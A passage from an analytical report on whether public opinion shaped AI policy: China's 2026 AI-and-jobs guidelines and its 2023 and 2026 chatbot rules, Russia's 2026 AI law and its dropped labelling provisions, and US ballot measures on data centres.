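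Officials also say they know the public is worried. At a press conference on 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, referred to the risk of job replacement "that the people care about". Lianhe Zaobao's *China's Planning Commission Is Closely Watching AI's Effect on Jobs* quotes her as promising better monitoring and basic social protection. Her statement shows awareness of the concern but reveals little about why the State Council acted, because it came after the guidelines and Chinese officials often present their policies as responses to popular concerns.

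### Youth unemployment and better AI

Youth unemployment gave the government another reason to act. In September 2026 the rate was 18 per cent among non-students aged 16 to 24, compared with 5.2 per cent for the whole urban workforce. Caixin Global (2026) lists weak youth hiring among the problems behind the June employment plan, along with an ageing population and rapid progress in AI.

Youth unemployment can explain why officials were sensitive about jobs, but it doesn't explain the October guidelines well. It was only 0.3 percentage points higher than a year earlier, and the government had already addressed it more directly. In May it told state-owned companies to raise the share of recruits they take from universities by more than five percentage points, as Li (2026) reported in *China unveils action plan to stabilize employment, expand hiring*. The October guidelines include training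 for graduates, but the buffer period and the caution about labour-intensive industries protect people who already have jobs. Making it harder to replace those workers could leave fewer openings for young people.

Improvements in AI are a more serious rival explanation. Between the two rankings, Chinese companies released much stronger models, and AI agents began doing office tasks that earlier chatbots could only describe. By the end of 2025, more than 30 per cent of manufacturers above a modest size had adopted AI. Chinese media reported effects on assembly-line workers, administrative assistants and junior accountants. Advisers who followed these developments could have become worried even if nobody in Wuhan had complained. The timing of the documents fits this explanation better, since the important changes in them began in August 2025, more than a year after the outcry.

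Scholars had also proposed similar policies. In a June 2025 article, Cai Fang, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argued that AI might destroy jobs sooner than it created new ones, and that law and policy should steer innovators towards creating work. Two months later, the AI Plus plan told officials to direct innovation towards areas likely to create jobs. No public record shows that Cai's article influenced the plan, but officials could have taken the idea from him or from economists with similar views. Expert advice and public opinion are not fully separate here, because Cai also wrote *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?* in response to growing public concern.

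Sheehan also reports a rumour that Vice Premier He Lifeng, who led the planning commission until 2023, became worried about AI and jobs and ordered a study, but strongly warns that it may be unreliable. If it is true, one powerful official's concern may have mattered as much as the public's, although the public reaction could have contributed to his concern.

The guidelines do not appear to be a reaction to mass job losses. Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, said that companies take time to adopt new AI on a large scale, so policymakers have a chance to prepare before the main effects reach workers (China Daily, as reported by the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad). Her account fits a government acting on what it expects AI to do and how it expects people to react.

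Public fear probably helped put job loss on the agenda. Several insiders said it did, and the planning commission acknowledges the worry. But the effect of this fear is hard to separate from the effect of better AI, which alarmed both the public and policy advisers during the same two years. If Sheehan had repeated his ranking exercise in late 2024, after the outcry in Wuhan but before the stronger models of 2025, a rise in concern about jobs would have suggested that the outcry was responsible. If concern had not yet risen, the technology would have been the more likely cause.

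## China: public comment on the chatbot rules of 2023 and 2026

Delivery riders and taxi drivers drew attention to their problems before any official asked, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) also invites public comment on draft rules. It did so for the 2023 rules on generative AI, where the main concerns were false or illegal content and misuse of personal data, and for the 2026 rules on companion chatbots, where they were emotional dependence and self-harm. The CAC rewrote both drafts after the comment period. Many of its changes matched objections from companies and legal scholars, but there is little evidence of what ordinary users asked for.

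### How the CAC collects comments

The CAC issues a draft alone, and other ministries sign the final version. Sheehan documents this pattern for the CAC's first two AI regulations. Six other agencies joined the CAC in issuing the 2023 rules, and four joined it in 2026. As with the algorithm rules, a change between the draft and the final text may therefore come from another ministry rather than from public comment.

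Both comment periods lasted 30 days, the usual minimum for ministry rules in China. The first ran from 11 April to 10 May 2023. The second ran from 27 December 2025 to 25 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. People could comment on the second draft by email or post, according to AI Spectrum India, citing Xinhua.

The CAC does not appear to have published the comments on either draft, or any replies to them. Researchers can only compare each draft with the final rules and look for people who had publicly objected to the clauses that changed. This method is more likely to detect the influence of companies, lawyers and academics, because they publish their opinions. A parent's email to the CAC leaves no public trace, even if an official read it and changed a clause because of it.

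Much of the discussion also happens before the public sees anything, in meetings with experts that outsiders know about mainly through interviews such as Sheehan's. By the time the comment period opens, the CAC has already decided to regulate, so the public can mostly influence how it regulates.

### The 2023 rules on generative AI

The law firm Zhong Lun set the April draft and the July measures side by side. The largest changes were these:

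| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI to serve the public, with no exemptions listed | Research and internal use exempt if the public gets no service |
| Training data | Companies must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Prohibited output | Companies must prevent it from recurring within three months, by retraining the model or other means | Companies must stop and remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities, with no three-month deadline |
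| Penalties where no other law sets one | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan, and suspension or closure of the service | Warnings and suspension, but no fines |
| Users' data | No profiling of users from what they type or how they use the service | No explicit ban on profiling |

Some of the draft's demands were nearly impossible to meet. Developers train language models on vast amounts of text from the internet, and nobody can guarantee that all of it is true. Retraining can make a model less likely to repeat a forbidden answer, but the model may still give it when a question is worded differently. The final measures kept the aims of these demands but required effort toward them rather than guaranteed results.

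The final measures dropped the wording that made providers responsible for the legitimacy of their training data's sources (Library of Congress, 2023). This change was smaller than it may appear, because Zhong Lun's comparison shows that providers still have to use data and underlying models from lawful sources.

In *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng tentatively credit industry and legal experts with several changes to the draft. They name Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime and three other technology companies, and research institutes affiliated with government ministries. Some of these had made public statements about the draft. The exemption for research and internal use fits their interests. It freed developers from the rules while they were building a model and reassured companies that wanted to use AI only in their own offices.

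Law and accounting firms described the process more generously. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), in a commentary for the law firm Han Kun, wrote that the CAC had widely absorbed public feedback, and PwC China (2023) made a similar claim. But "the public" in a Chinese consultation includes companies, so even if the firms are right, ordinary people may have had no influence.

The final measures required companies to publish their procedures and time limits for handling complaints, and to respond when people asked to see, copy or correct their personal information. But users lost the ban on profiling, as well as some protection against addiction. The draft had told companies to prevent any user from relying too heavily on AI or becoming addicted to it, while the final measures covered only minors. The CAC also removed a requirement to check users' real identities (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2023), though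 a separate regulation on synthetic media already required such checks.

The Party leadership could have caused the softening even without public comments. On 28 April 2023, midway through the comment period, the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of general-purpose AI and an environment that favours innovation, as well as to risks. The official questions and answers on the measures listed this instruction first among the reasons for the measures. The final text added three articles promoting innovation, and its new signatories included the ministries for science and industry and the state planning agency, whose work includes promoting technology.

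The timetable also left officials little time to read comments carefully. The CAC approved the measures internally on 23 May, 13 days after the comment period closed, and published them in July. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) called three months from draft to final text unusually quick. The regulation on synthetic media had taken ten months. Officials could have read comments as they arrived, but such a fast process would have favoured objections they already knew from meetings with companies and experts.

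### What came before the companion chatbot draft

Companion chatbots play a friend, partner or relative, and remember enough about the user to continue the relationship across conversations. In China, early problems with them mostly involved sexual content. In April 2023, the developer MiniMax removed its companion app Glow from several app stores because of pornographic content, according to Sixth Tone. In June 2025, Shanghai's internet regulator summoned the operator of another app, Zhumengdao, over vulgar content and ordered it to fix its moderation immediately, according to MLex's *China AI chatbot operator summoned by Shanghai regulator over content moderation failures* (2025).

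Guangdong province removed an AI app over indecent text and audio around the same time. MLex's *China's Guangdong province pulls AI app, tightens Internet enforcement in Q2* (2025) cites the regulator's quarterly report on complaints and enforcement. Complaints may therefore have reached officials, but it is unclear from the summary whether one led to this inspection. The regulator relied on the Cybersecurity Law and the 2023 rules, so it did not need a new regulation to act against pornography.

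The new draft went much further, covering dependence and suicide. The best-known incidents of that kind had happened abroad. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after sharing suicidal thoughts with a character on the American service Character.AI (Caixin Global, 2025). His mother sued the company. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) write that Chinese policy specialists often cited the case, and that China had seen no incident that received comparable publicity. In September 2025 a Chinese standards body listed dependence on human-like AI among the risks in its safety framework.

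Officials gave a similar account. In a commentary released with the draft, Li Qiangzhi of a government-affiliated research academy cited the Character.AI lawsuits and Italy's penalties against the companion app Replika. Jia and Long (2026), also of Han Kun, wrote that extreme incidents reported in the media had sped up regulation. They did not identify the incidents, but may have meant the foreign ones.

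The draft also applied to AI the approach of earlier Chinese rules, which limited how long minors could play video games and required a "minor mode" on phones. Its reminder to take a break after two hours resembles a Californian rule that sets the limit at three hours.

### What changed in the 2026 rules

The draft covered AI that imitates human personality and engages in "emotional interaction", a phrase broad enough to include almost any chatbot. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps write Chinese technical standards, proposed applying the rules only to conversations that meet at least two of three criteria: the system is actively recognising emotions, the emotions it recognises affect its answers, and it has a structured empathetic style. The rules would not apply to an office assistant that always sounds sympathetic but ignores the user's mood, because it would meet only one.

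The CAC chose a simpler solution. The final text covers only "continuous" emotional interaction and excludes customer service, factual questions, work assistants, education and research (Geopolitechs, *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, 2026). This helped companies with general-purpose chatbots, but Dong and Wang (2026) still found that the definitions needed work. Some doubt remains, for example, about whether the rules apply when a person asks an ordinary chatbot for legal advice about a divorce, then returns every night to talk about being lonely.

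The clause on training data worried companies most. Nearly all Chinese consumer AI products used conversations to improve their models unless the user opted out, but the draft would have required separate consent from each user. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* warned that such data would become almost impossible to obtain. Singer and Sheehan predicted in February 2026 that the CAC would soften or remove the clause, and in April it did. Companies now need separate consent only for conversations that contain sensitive personal information, which would probably include a user's account of a medical condition but not an opinion about a film.

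The CAC also dropped the requirement that a human take over a conversation when a user clearly raised suicide or self-harm, which would have required companies to have trained staff available at all hours. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum had warned that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make things worse. Companies must still intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact.

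The draft banned chatbots from imitating older users' relatives. The final rules require only guidance, warnings and help, and encourage companies to develop companionship services for the elderly. Companies gained a market. Some lonely or bereaved people may have welcomed the change, while other people may have wanted to keep the ban to protect their parents from manipulation. There is no public record of which of these groups wrote to the CAC.

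The rules for minors became stricter. The draft would have let parents permit emotional companionship services for their children. The final version bans virtual partners and relatives for everyone under 18, even if their parents agree, and requires parental consent for other human-like services only for children under 14. The lower age limit for consent may answer a legal objection. Geopolitechs had pointed out that data law let a 16-year-old consent to the use of personal data, while the draft also required a guardian's consent. But no technical problem required a complete ban on virtual partners.

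Parents may have asked for the ban, and the media were discussing the problem. On 27 March 2026, City News Service's *Soft Porn-spewing Chatbots Need to Shut Up* attacked companion apps for using suggestive stories to attract customers, including minors. The article probably came too late to influence the final rules, because the comment period had ended two months earlier and the CAC published the rules only two weeks after the article appeared.

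The penalties also became harsher, unlike in 2023. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations, and up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) when a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. These sums are trivial for a large technology company, and the authorities' power to shut down a service is a much greater threat.

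### What companies withdrew

On 30 June 2026, two weeks before the rules took effect, Tencent removed the companion service from its chatbot Yuanbao. ByteDance's Doubao, China's most popular chatbot app, stopped offering companions to minors. Siu, Osawa and Yang of The Information described a lonely 15-year-old in Shanghai who relied on her Doubao companion for emotional support and dreaded losing it. Companies that run other chatbots later reported an influx of users from Doubao, so some people may have become attached to a different chatbot instead.

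The rules probably explain the changes for minors, which match the ban closely. Tencent's decision is harder to attribute to them. Sixth Tone links the companies' earlier restrictions mainly to sexual content, and the business may also have become less attractive. Two leading companion apps, one owned by ByteDance and one by MiniMax, had already lost more than 12 per cent of their monthly users in the year to June 2025.

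### When mass comments have changed a text

Large numbers of comments can matter in China, as earlier consultations show. In 2011 the National People's Congress received more than 230,000 comments on a draft income tax law that would have taxed monthly earnings above 3,000 yuan. Most people who commented on the threshold thought it was too low, and the final law raised it to 3,500. Because the threshold was a single number that affected people's pay, officials could easily see what the public wanted and grant part of it.

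China's state planning agency published a draft health reform plan in October 2008 and received tens of thousands of comments in a month. In *Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Kornreich (2019) studied the comments and the revisions and found that the government was particularly responsive to health workers. It needed their cooperation to carry out the reform. AI companies have a similar advantage, since the CAC depends on them to build the safeguards it requires.

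Researchers chose to study these consultations partly because they attracted so many comments, so the findings can't show how often an ordinary consultation changes a rule. But they suggest that comments have more effect when they come from people who must carry out the policy, or when very many people want the same simple change. Companies have to carry out the AI rules, but there is no sign that very many members of the public wanted the same simple change in 2023 or 2026.

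### Public influence or technical correction

If consultation mainly lets experts and companies correct technical errors, the changes should make a rule clearer or more practical without altering its purpose. The narrower scope, the softer duties on training data in 2023 and the removal of the human takeover requirement all fit this description. Some other changes were more than technical. In 2026 the CAC dropped the ban on profiling and weakened the consent rule, most plausibly because both were expensive for companies, and users lost privacy as a result.

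The evidence that the public influenced the 2023 measures is very weak. No public record shows what ordinary people wanted from the measures before the CAC wrote its draft. The CAC received comments and changed the text, but the objections researchers can identify came from companies and experts. The Politburo's instruction could also explain the changes.

The evidence that public opinion influenced policy is somewhat stronger for the 2026 rules. Public concern about sexual content and minors preceded them, and regulators knew about it because they had already punished companies over the issue. The ban on virtual partners for minors may be a response to that concern, and it went against the companies' interests. Yet the government has restricted children's use of technology for years without waiting for a consultation, and foreign lawsuits had already alarmed its advisers. The duty to prevent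 dependence among adults, which the CAC had dropped in 2023, returned in 2026 after those lawsuits, and there is no known campaign for it by Chinese users.

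## Russia: the AI law of 2026

Russia's Ministry of Digital Development invited comments on a draft general AI law in the spring of 2026. Much less of that draft survived than of China's chatbot rules, which China's internet regulator made easier for companies to follow after inviting comments. The AI risks at stake in Russia were deception by synthetic images and recordings, and automated decisions that leave people no way to reach a human being. The law Vladimir Putin signed in July does not require labels on AI-made content or let people insist on human service, although most Russians polled said such content needs labels.

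### The draft of March 2026

The ministry accepted comments from 18 March to 15 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Development opened consultation on draft Law*. The law firm KKMP explained at the time that the ministry could then revise the text before it went to the State Duma, the lower house of parliament.

*Draft Law on AI Technology Regulation* (Soloviova, 2026) reports that the draft would have required owners of AI services to mark synthetic images, audio and video with both a visible warning and a machine-readable tag. Services with more than 100,000 daily users in Russia would have had to check content for labels and either add a missing label or delete the content. Those with more than 500,000 would also have taken on the duties of "organisers of information dissemination", which Russian law requires to store users' messages and give the security services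 access to them. The draft would therefore have extended surveillance as well as consumer protection.

Companies that sold goods or services without human involvement had to tell customers they were using AI, and notify people when AI made a decision on its own that affected their rights. Customers could refuse AI and ask for a person only in cases that the government would choose later. If the government left bank loans off its list, an applicant rejected by a program would learn that AI had made the decision but could not demand to deal with a person.

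Other provisions dealt with state security. Government systems and critical infrastructure could use only "trusted" models from an official register. Federal security bodies would verify these models, and operators would have to test their own AI systems for possible illegal uses, according to Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework*.

### What the law contains

The bill reached the Duma on 25 June under a new name, "On Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies". Deputies passed it on 8 July, completing all three readings within two days (CNews, *How Russia Will Regulate AI to Support Spiritual and Moral Values*, 2026). Putin signed it on 26 July as Federal Law 243-FZ. The table compares the two texts, using summaries from three legal commentaries: Soloviova's, Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026),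 and Thotahewage and Tarasenko's *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (2026).

| Subject | March draft | Law 243-FZ |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI in general | Large general-purpose models with at least 1 billion parameters |
| Labels on AI content | Compulsory | Voluntary, but services must let users add a warning |
| Large platforms | Check for labels, then add missing ones or delete the content | Give users a way to add a label |
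| Refusing service by AI | A right in cases chosen by the government | No such right |
| Liability for harm | Some rules | No rules |
| State systems and critical infrastructure | Only registered "trusted" models | Government may require "sovereign" or "national" models |
| Foreign AI | A ban on cross-border AI | No ban |
| Training on copyrighted works | Allowed for developers generally, with lawful or public access | Allowed only for sovereign and national models, on similar terms |
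| Main provisions start | 1 September 2027 | 1 September 2026 |

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The threshold excludes most simple programs, including many that score loan applications or recognise faces. Even if the right to human service had survived, the narrower scope would have excluded many of the automated decisions people encounter.

Only a model that a Russian company develops entirely by itself counts as sovereign. A national model can use foreign open-source components, so a Russian company could build one on the Chinese models Qwen or DeepSeek. Developers of both kinds must keep users' data in Russian-owned data centres in Russia, and their models must pass a check for compliance with Russian law and "traditional Russian moral values". In return, the developers can receive state support and easier access to data.

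The law mainly promotes the AI industry. Klerk's *Legislative Regulation of AI* (2026) explains that the law contains no penalties of its own and imposes no new duties on companies that merely use AI.

### How labelling became voluntary

The government weakened the labelling rules in two steps. By early May it had removed the platforms' duty to check content. Owners of AI services still had to add a machine-readable tag in cases the government would specify, but the service and the user would decide together whether to show a visible warning. RIA Novosti's *Online Resources in Russia Will Not Be Responsible for Checking AI Content* (2026) attributes this information to Digital Economy, an industry association, which said the government had taken companies' proposals into account.

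By 22 June the compulsory tag had been dropped too, according to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026). Sostav's *State Duma Rejects Bill on Mandatory Labelling of AI Content* (2026) reports that the Duma also rejected a separate bill on compulsory labels that month because deputies thought it would be hard to implement. That bill may have been the one on synthetic video that the Duma had been considering since 2025, which had a companion bill setting penalties for missing labels.

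From 1 March 2027, the final law requires platforms with more than 500,000 daily Russian users to provide a tool that lets users attach a warning to AI-made audio or visual material. Someone faking a politician's speech has no reason to use the tool, though honest users may well do so.

Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Development excluded user right provisions from Bill* dates the removal of the user-rights provisions to 25 June. The bill reached the Duma the same day, so the ministry may have decided earlier and only revealed the change then.

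### Who wanted the changes

Companies objected most visibly to having to check content for AI labels. The Chamber of Commerce and Industry, several trade associations and large companies called such checks technically impossible, according to New Day's *Russian Authorities Free Website Owners from Monitoring AI Labels* (2026). Digital Economy argued that no tool could reliably identify AI-made content, so platforms would have to pay people to inspect content.

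A hypothetical example shows why automatic checks are difficult. Suppose users upload a million items a day, 100,000 of them made by AI. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the AI-made items and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest would flag 90,000 items correctly and 45,000 incorrectly. If a platform deleted everything flagged, a third of its deletions would be mistakes, and it would still miss 10,000 AI-made items.

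Anton Gorelkin, a deputy chair of the Duma's information policy committee, objected that the rule would mean labelling 90 per cent of the internet while fraudsters labelled nothing. A participant in the later discussions told the newspaper Vedomosti that the drafters had dropped compulsory labels because they would have no practical effect, since people who make deepfakes would use foreign services.

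The staff of Dmitry Grigorenko, the deputy prime minister who heads the government's administrative office, confirmed that the government softened the May version after talks with business. This is unusually direct evidence of who influenced the text. In the Chinese cases, researchers had to rely on advisers' recollections or compare drafts with companies' known interests.

The role of the largest AI developers is less clear. RB.RU's *Russia Adopts Its First Law on AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the lawyer Shermet Kurbanov, who named the state-controlled bank Sber and the technology company Yandex among the firms that would gain most. They may have lobbied for the law, but gaining from it isn't evidence that they did. According to RB.RU's earlier report on the May draft, the retailer Wildberries & Russ objected publicly that constant notices about AI would annoy customers and that companies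 outside the public sector should not have to use trusted models. The final law contains neither requirement.

The Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation, which advises on private law, also criticised the draft, objecting that parts of it contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright. Denuo credits this criticism with the removal of several provisions, including the rules on liability, trusted models and cross-border AI. The explanation is convincing for liability, which the Civil Code already covers, but less so for trusted models, which raise few questions of private law and which companies also opposed.

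None of these objections clearly explains why the right to human service disappeared. A bank can let a customer speak to an employee without having a deepfake detector. In general, the ministry held that the law should be a framework, with separate laws for fields such as medicine, transport and education. That could justify moving the right to other laws, but not abandoning it. Cost may also have been a reason, since companies would have had to keep staff for customers who refused AI. The government also had its own plans for AI. On 7 July Grigorenko said it intended to introduce 40 AI-based services, according to Vedomosti's *Putin Signs Law on Support for AI Development* (2026).

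### Postponed or abandoned

www1.ru reported that the government had left copyright, liability, data centres and cross-border models to later acts. Labelling and the right to human service were not among the subjects it listed as postponed. The law does let the government set requirements for preventing risks in particular industries, so officials could still restore some protection by decree.

In August, within weeks of Putin signing the law, a working group of the same Presidential Council proposed amendments to revive labelling, with compulsory warnings on images, audio and video created with large models. Pavel Krasheninnikov, who chairs the Duma's committee on legislation, led the group. SecurityLab's *The Law Is Not Even a Month Old* (2026) lists serious gaps in the proposal, which named no agency to set the label format, set no specific penalty for a missing label, and did not say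 who was responsible when one person made a video and another shared it.

The group's other main proposal, on copyright, would let authors forbid developers to train AI on their works. Authors who did not forbid this would usually be paid. The amendments would reverse the law's free access to works for training. They reflect the interests of authors and publishers at least as much as those of people who fear deepfakes.

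By the autumn, no government bill had restored the right to human service. In October the ministry was preparing six decrees to fill in the law's details. Experts had separately published a draft law on the safe use of AI, with protections for users and rules on responsibility for AI's mistakes, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *A Law for the Neural Network* (2026), but the draft did not commit the government to anything.

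### What Russians told pollsters

VTsIOM interviewed 1,600 adults by telephone on 3 July 2026, according to Interfax's *Two-Thirds of Russians Support Using AI Only in Some Fields* (2026). Seventy-seven per cent said it was necessary to label products, images and decisions made with AI, up from 73 per cent in 2024 and 69 per cent in 2023. If the 2023 poll was about as large, sampling error would rarely produce an eight-point rise.

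Sixty-seven per cent of respondents wanted people to use AI only in some fields, 19 per cent approved of using it everywhere, and 9 per cent opposed it altogether. VTsIOM calls these attitudes stable, since the share favouring limited use was also 67 per cent in 2023, though Interfax puts it at 61 per cent in 2024.

VTsIOM conducted this poll after the government had dropped compulsory labelling but five days before the Duma's final vote, and published the results on 27 July, the day after Putin signed the law. The 2023 and 2024 results are therefore better evidence of what officials could have known while drafting. The poll question also differed from the policy. People who think labels are necessary may not want the state to fine those who leave them off, and the question included labels on "decisions", which the bill's labelling rules did not cover.

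VTsIOM has been a state-owned company since 2003, when the government gave it a new board. Its director, Yuri Levada, left that year with most of the staff to found the Levada Center. Because the state owns VTsIOM, officials could very likely see the results, and VTsIOM has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. This makes a finding at odds with a new law more credible than one that supported it. But the Kremlin may not have considered AI labels a sensitive subject. VTsIOM presented the poll as a study of ethics, so few readers would have taken it as criticism of the law.

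The research company MAR Consult asked about the law itself in a survey published in September. Open Systems' *Most Russians Are Worried about AI Risks and Demand Strict Regulation* (2026) reports that 69 per cent supported a law strictly regulating the development and use of AI, while 16 per cent thought regulation unnecessary. Support reached 85 per cent among people aged 55 to 65. The article doesn't give the sample size, so the age figures may be imprecise.

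| Measure or principle | Support in MAR Consult's survey (%) | In Law 243-FZ? |
|---|---|---|
| People must know when they are dealing with AI | 73 | No general duty |
| Ban AI in critical decisions, such as in courts and medicine | 47 | No |
| Hold developers responsible for errors | 43 | No special rules |
| Compulsory certification | 38 | Only checks for sovereign and national models |
| Labels on AI content | 38 | Voluntary |
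| Fines | 27 | No |

The first row comes from a separate question. The other five add up to more than 100 per cent, so respondents could evidently choose several measures. This probably explains why only 38 per cent chose labels, about half of VTsIOM's figure. It is easy to approve of labels when a pollster asks about them alone, but people choosing from a list tend to pick what matters most to them. Respondents' main concern, at 52 per cent, was algorithmic errors that endanger life or health, which labels do little about. Manipulation and fakes, which labels can help with, followed at 47 per cent, and the replacement of workers at 45 per cent.

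These results suggest that most people supported labelling but did not care much about it. A government that rejected it would disappoint most people only slightly. Companies that would have to pay to check every upload cared much more, and could explain their objections to the officials rewriting the draft.

### Other ways to reach the government

Russians had few better ways to press for the provisions. The Duma passed the law about ten weeks before the parliamentary election of September 2026, but voters could not realistically remove the ruling party, United Russia, which held more than two-thirds of the seats. In a competitive election, an opposition party might have attacked the deputies for dropping a measure that three-quarters of the public supported. The public also had almost no time to react to the bill, because the Duma took it from first reading to last in two days.

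Petitions are an even weaker channel. A national proposal on the official website for public initiatives has needed 100,000 electronic signatures within a year before an expert group reviews it, and the group can reject it. Parliament sent the AI bill to Putin on 17 July, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), about three weeks after receiving it. That left far too little time for a new petition to influence the bill.

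People have challenged one use of AI in court, facial recognition by the police. In 2019 a Moscow court dismissed a claim by the activist Alena Popova over the city's camera network. That year the police identified Nikolai Glukhin, who had travelled on the Moscow metro with a cardboard figure of a jailed protester, and a court fined him. He took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2023 that the use of facial recognition against him had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. By then Russia had left the European human rights convention and no longer carried out the court's new judgments.

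The new law does not help such people. The Moskva news agency's *State Duma Adopts Law on Support for AI Development* (2026) reports that it covers only very large models and allows separate laws and presidential acts to govern AI in policing, public order and defence. Street protest against facial recognition is also unusually risky, because the police can use the same cameras to find the protesters.

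Putin's annual televised question session lets people complain to him directly, and local officials sometimes repair a road or pay an overdue benefit soon afterwards. AI came up in December 2023, when a student using an AI-generated double of Putin asked him about the technology's dangers. Putin joked that only one person should look like him and speak with his voice. Organisers choose which questions go on air, so the session is better evidence of what the Kremlin is willing to discuss than of what worries people most.

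### The fear of losing foreign AI

The law may have followed public opinion in one respect, by leaving out the ban on cross-border AI. Many Russians use foreign chatbots and had reason to fear losing them after the authorities blocked Facebook and Instagram in 2022. Officials could have decided that taking away a popular tool shortly before an election would cause more anger than leaving deepfakes unlabelled.

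This is plausible, but no direct evidence supports it. Neither VTsIOM's July poll nor MAR Consult's published results show how many people feared such a ban, and the government's explanations for softening the draft concern business. Companies shared ordinary users' interest in avoiding a ban. As Denuo points out, they often build their own services on foreign open-source models, and a broad ban could have disrupted those services. Officials who wanted Russian firms to adopt AI quickly would have had good reason to drop the ban even without public objections.

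From 1 March 2027 the government can also limit foreign AI by specifying where organisations may use only sovereign or national models. Thotahewage and Tarasenko expect this to affect mainly state information systems, but warn that the list of restricted uses could grow. Existing systems that keep their data in Russia have until September 2032 to comply. The rules do not restrict ordinary users for now, and they give domestic developers a protected market.

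### Why the popular provisions lost

The public supported labelling well before the law, and officials almost certainly knew this. They may have responded to it at first, since the March draft contained what most people wanted. But the ministry could also have copied labelling rules that China and the European Union had already adopted, and the draft's broader controls on platforms suit a government that wants to supervise the internet. Support for labels then reached its highest level in VTsIOM's series just as the government made them voluntary.

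The strongest defence of the officials is that they rejected a measure that would not have worked. People want labels because they don't want to be deceived, but a rule that only honest users follow could make unlabelled fakes look more trustworthy. On this view, the government ignored the public's request without harming the public's interests. The argument is reasonable for labels, but it doesn't apply to telling customers that they are dealing with AI, which 73 per cent wanted in MAR Consult's survey and which a company can easily do.

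Business pressure is a good explanation for the first retreat on labelling, because the government confirmed it. The later changes probably had several causes, including lawyers' objections, the preference for a framework law and the aim of building a competitive Russian AI industry. The case is also consistent with Guriev and Treisman's account of rulers who protect their popularity, because worry about AI had not visibly damaged Putin's popularity. This supports their theory only weakly, since an elected government facing an organised industry and a mildly interested public might have made the same choice.

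Lawyers and copyright holders are behind the August amendments. If parliament adopts the amendments, compulsory labels will look like a delayed response to the 77 per cent public support in July, but crediting the public would first require ruling out the influence of these groups.

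## United States: local opposition to data centres

Most Russians wanted labels on AI-made content, but they had no vote on the law that left labels voluntary. Americans who object to a data centre, a large building full of computers on which companies train and run AI, can often vote on it directly. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in 40 of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Voters most feared higher electricity bills and damage to their surroundings, not anything an AI system might do. The votes are strong evidence that public opinion can change policy in a democracy, but weaker evidence that worry about AI itself did so.

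### Why people could act on data centres

Residents can hold a local official responsible for a data centre, which they can't do for most AI risks. A data centre needs land, which the local council often has to rezone, and a connection to the electricity grid, which state regulators oversee. Councils discuss zoning in open meetings where residents can speak, and residents can later vote against members who ignored them.

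In many places voters can also overrule the council. MultiState, a firm that tracks state politics, counts 23 states where citizens can put measures on the ballot. Citizens can propose a new rule through an initiative, or use a referendum to hold a vote on whether to keep a decision officials have already made. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* notes that rules adopted this way can last longer than ordinary council ordinances. One measure in Kansas bans for ten years any data centre that uses more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026).

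Officials and judges can still keep a question off the ballot. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* describes several attempts to secure a vote. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions lacked legal descriptions of the land. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not force a vote on a developer's tax incentives. In Ohio, campaigners needed 413,487 signatures for a statewide ban on data centres above 25 megawatts, and their proposal did not qualify for 2026.

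Opponents of data centres can also return to local ballots after a defeat at state level. Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a statewide moratorium on data centres, and in November voters in Maine approved four local restrictions.

### How opposition grew

Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces the current opposition largely to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from a facility owned by Elon Musk's xAI. By April 2026, data centres had become a voting issue for many people, according to Michigan Public's *Data center disputes have been local. But the midterms might change that* (2026). In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that lawmakers in more than ten states had introduced bills on data centres. Republican politicians had mostly followed President Trump in supporting the industry, but some had begun to raise concerns after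 hearing from angry supporters.

Gallup found that about 71 per cent of Americans opposed a data centre in their area and barely a quarter favoured one, McDowell News' *Data center politics* reports. An August survey published by Heatmap put opposition at 75 per cent. The surveys differ too much for the four-point gap to show that opposition was still growing.

It is harder to count the projects that opponents have blocked or delayed. Some developers withdraw before a council votes, and others propose projects they may never build. In August 2026 more than 1,800 projects, about 90 per cent of them data centres, were waiting to connect to the main Texas grid, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Their combined requests came to 474 gigawatts, about five times the most electricity the grid has ever supplied at once. The chair of the state's utility commission said in June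 that much of this demand would never arrive. A count of stalled projects could therefore include many that would have failed even without opposition.

### Electricity bills and fear of AI

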